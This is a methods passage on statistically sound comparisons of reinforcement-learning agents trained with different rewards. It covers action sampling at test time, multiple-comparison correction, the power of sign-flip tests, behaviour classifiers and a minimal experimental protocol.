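At test time, an agent can either draw actions from its policy's probabilities or always take the most likely action, and the experimenter has to decide which. In the earlier example with a risky and a safe path, the imperfect agent took the risky path on 82, 62 and 38 per cent of trips at penalties of 5, 15 and 25. If it always took its more likely option, the figures would be 100, 100 and 0. The difference between the first two penalties would vanish, and the difference between the last two would grow from 24 percentage points to 100.

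Reveron-Fonseca sampled each action from the agent's probabilities, while Malegaonkar and colleagues always took the most likely one. Both methods are valid, but their success rates measure slightly different things. Agents trained to choose unpredictably should be tested at least once with sampled actions, because that is how they acted during training. The rate of extra random actions, such as the 5 per cent in *Pong*, must be the same for every agent.

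### Choices made after seeing the results

A driving simulator can record dozens of behaviour measures. If an experimenter tests ten independent measures and there is no real difference between two groups, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An experimenter who then reports only that measure, under a name like "boldness", is presenting a chance result as a difference in behaviour.

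Holm's correction is a standard protection against false positives when an experimenter tests many measures. With ten p-values, the experimenter compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. But no correction works unless the experimenter counts every measure tried. Reveron-Fonseca therefore fixed the main comparisons before training began. The decisive test used 64 maps that had not appeared in any run, and the software blocked attempts to repeat it with a different analysis. Comparisons that Reveron-Fonseca added after a first look at the data count as exploratory.

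Choosing among seeds or saved versions of an agent raises the same problem. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who select which seeds to report can, in effect, make many comparisons without noticing. In *Gran Turismo*, choosing saved versions by two different criteria produced a sizeable gap in overtaking, even though the agents had the same reward.

A fair comparison also needs enough pairs of runs for the planned test to be able to reach statistical significance. Reveron-Fonseca used a sign-flip test, which calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear if the two labels in each pair of runs were swapped at random. Five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The test therefore cannot reach the 5 per cent level with five pairs, even if they all differ strongly in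 the same direction. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

### Telling agents apart by their behaviour

Two agents' averages can differ significantly even when it is hard to tell which agent produced a given run. In the worked example, suppose the true difference is 0.10 and the experimenter knows both averages exactly. A rule that assigns each run to the nearer average would be right for only 68 per cent of runs after 100 episodes, and for about 56 per cent of single episodes. With 100 runs per reward, the difference would be almost seven times its standard error, but the rule would be no more accurate.

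A classifier can test directly whether the reward is recognisable from an agent's behaviour. The experimenter sets aside one run from each of the two rewards, trains the classifier on the behaviour in the remaining runs, and uses it to predict the rewards of the two unseen runs. This is repeated until every run has been set aside once. Accuracy should be close to 50 per cent if the rewards make no difference. With ten runs per reward, random guessing would get 15 or more of the 20 right about 2 per cent of the time. A classifier's predictions are not fully independent, because its training sets overlap, so it is better to estimate the chance level by shuffling the reward labels between runs many times and repeating the whole procedure each time.

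The test has to use runs that the classifier was not trained on. If the classifier was trained on other episodes from the same runs, it can learn the quirks of each policy, including those that come only from its seed. It might then separate two groups of runs almost perfectly even though both used the same reward.

The classifier should use only measures that are independent of the rewards, which also rules out close substitutes for rewarded measures, such as lap time if a reward function encourages speed. A second classifier that uses the rewarded measures is useful for comparison. If it can tell the agents apart and the restricted one cannot, the agents differ in what was rewarded but not in any wider style that the independent measures captured.

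In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tested classification on a large scale, but they used prompts rather than rewards to determine how their agents behaved. They told a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play a text adventure as a character with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". They then used classifiers to try to identify both from records of play.

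| Model that played the game | Motivation identified (chance 25%) | Moral outlook identified (chance 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

The first row is probably close to the best case. Starace and Soule kept only episodes that fitted the assigned character well, which is a little like keeping only the agents that earned a high reward. The records also included the players' questions, and a question about what a sceptre is worth almost reveals the player's motivation. The training and test episodes were different but came from the same model.

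The other rows show the classifiers' results on new models without retraining. Motivation was still recognisable, but much less so. The classifiers recognised players motivated by wealth with every model, but largely failed on those motivated by safety. A new model is a bigger change than a new seed, so the drop doesn't predict how well a classifier would do on unseen training runs. But it shows that near-perfect accuracy can depend on features specific to the agents that supplied the training data.

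Moral outlook was hard to identify even in the original model. Starace and Soule point out that an agent may help someone out of kindness, because a rule requires it, or to gain an ally. Agents that exploited others were easier to recognise.

The measures used in the ForageWorld study would suit such a classifier better than simple totals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues stopped all learning and put the trained agents in new arenas. They measured how evenly the agents spread their time over the map, how directly they returned to known places, and which features of a feeding place predicted a return to it. The agents avoided places where they had met more predators and preferred those they had visited recently. The reward depended on health, food, water and energy, with no separate term for predators, so this avoidance measures caution independently of the reward, although predators can affect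 the reward through health.

A simple model of such choices makes the probability of returning to place *i* proportional to

$$e^{\,b_1 \times \text{predators}_i \,+\, b_2 \times \text{recency}_i}$$

If *b*₁ is −0.5, two extra encounters with predators make an agent about 37 per cent as likely to choose a place, other things being equal. The experimenter can estimate *b*₁ for each run and compare it between rewards. *b*₁ is a more specific sign of caution than time spent near the start, because it is based on choices between known places, so an agent doesn't count as cautious merely for staying put.

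All the ForageWorld agents had the same reward, so the study shows how to measure behaviour but not how reward changes it. It also shows why reward totals are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Agents that could see only ahead searched in denser, more local patterns than agents that could see all round, yet the two groups ended with similar performance.

### A minimal protocol

For two rewards, A and B, a reasonable minimum would be:

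1. **Plan the comparison.** List the behaviour measures, mark which ones either reward pays for, and write down the expected direction and the smallest difference that would matter. Fix the statistical test.
2. **Run a pilot on separate seeds.** Use it to tune both rewards with equal effort and to estimate how much runs vary, then calculate how many runs the comparison needs. Ten per reward is a sensible starting point, but the worked example needed 18.
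3. **Train A and B alike.** Keep the seeds, algorithm, network, training budget, time limit, rules for ending an episode and any partners the same, and bring the rewards to a similar size.
4. **Add a same-reward control.** Train another group on A with new seeds and put it through the same analysis as if it had a different reward. If A differs from A about as much as it differs from B, there is no evidence of an effect. One control group can match or differ by luck, so it is also worth comparing every pair of individual runs.
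5. **Check that the agents have learned.** Plot behaviour over training and score all agents under both rewards.
6. **Test the finished agents on new levels.** Use the same levels and the same way of choosing actions for everyone. Report the average for each run, and classify unseen runs from independent measures alone.
7. **Repeat the training in a second environment.** Choose one where the intended behaviour has a clear equivalent, such as keeping away from predators in one world and from fast traffic in another. This checks whether the reward design works more widely. It does not replace a transfer test of the original agents.

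With ten runs per group, three groups and two environments, the design requires 60 full training runs, plus the pilot. Reveron-Fonseca trained and re-evaluated 60 agents in a small grid world in about six and a half hours on one laptop. The same design may take too much compute in a large driving simulator. An experimenter who can do only one run per reward can still measure how the two agents differ, but cannot attribute the difference to their rewards.
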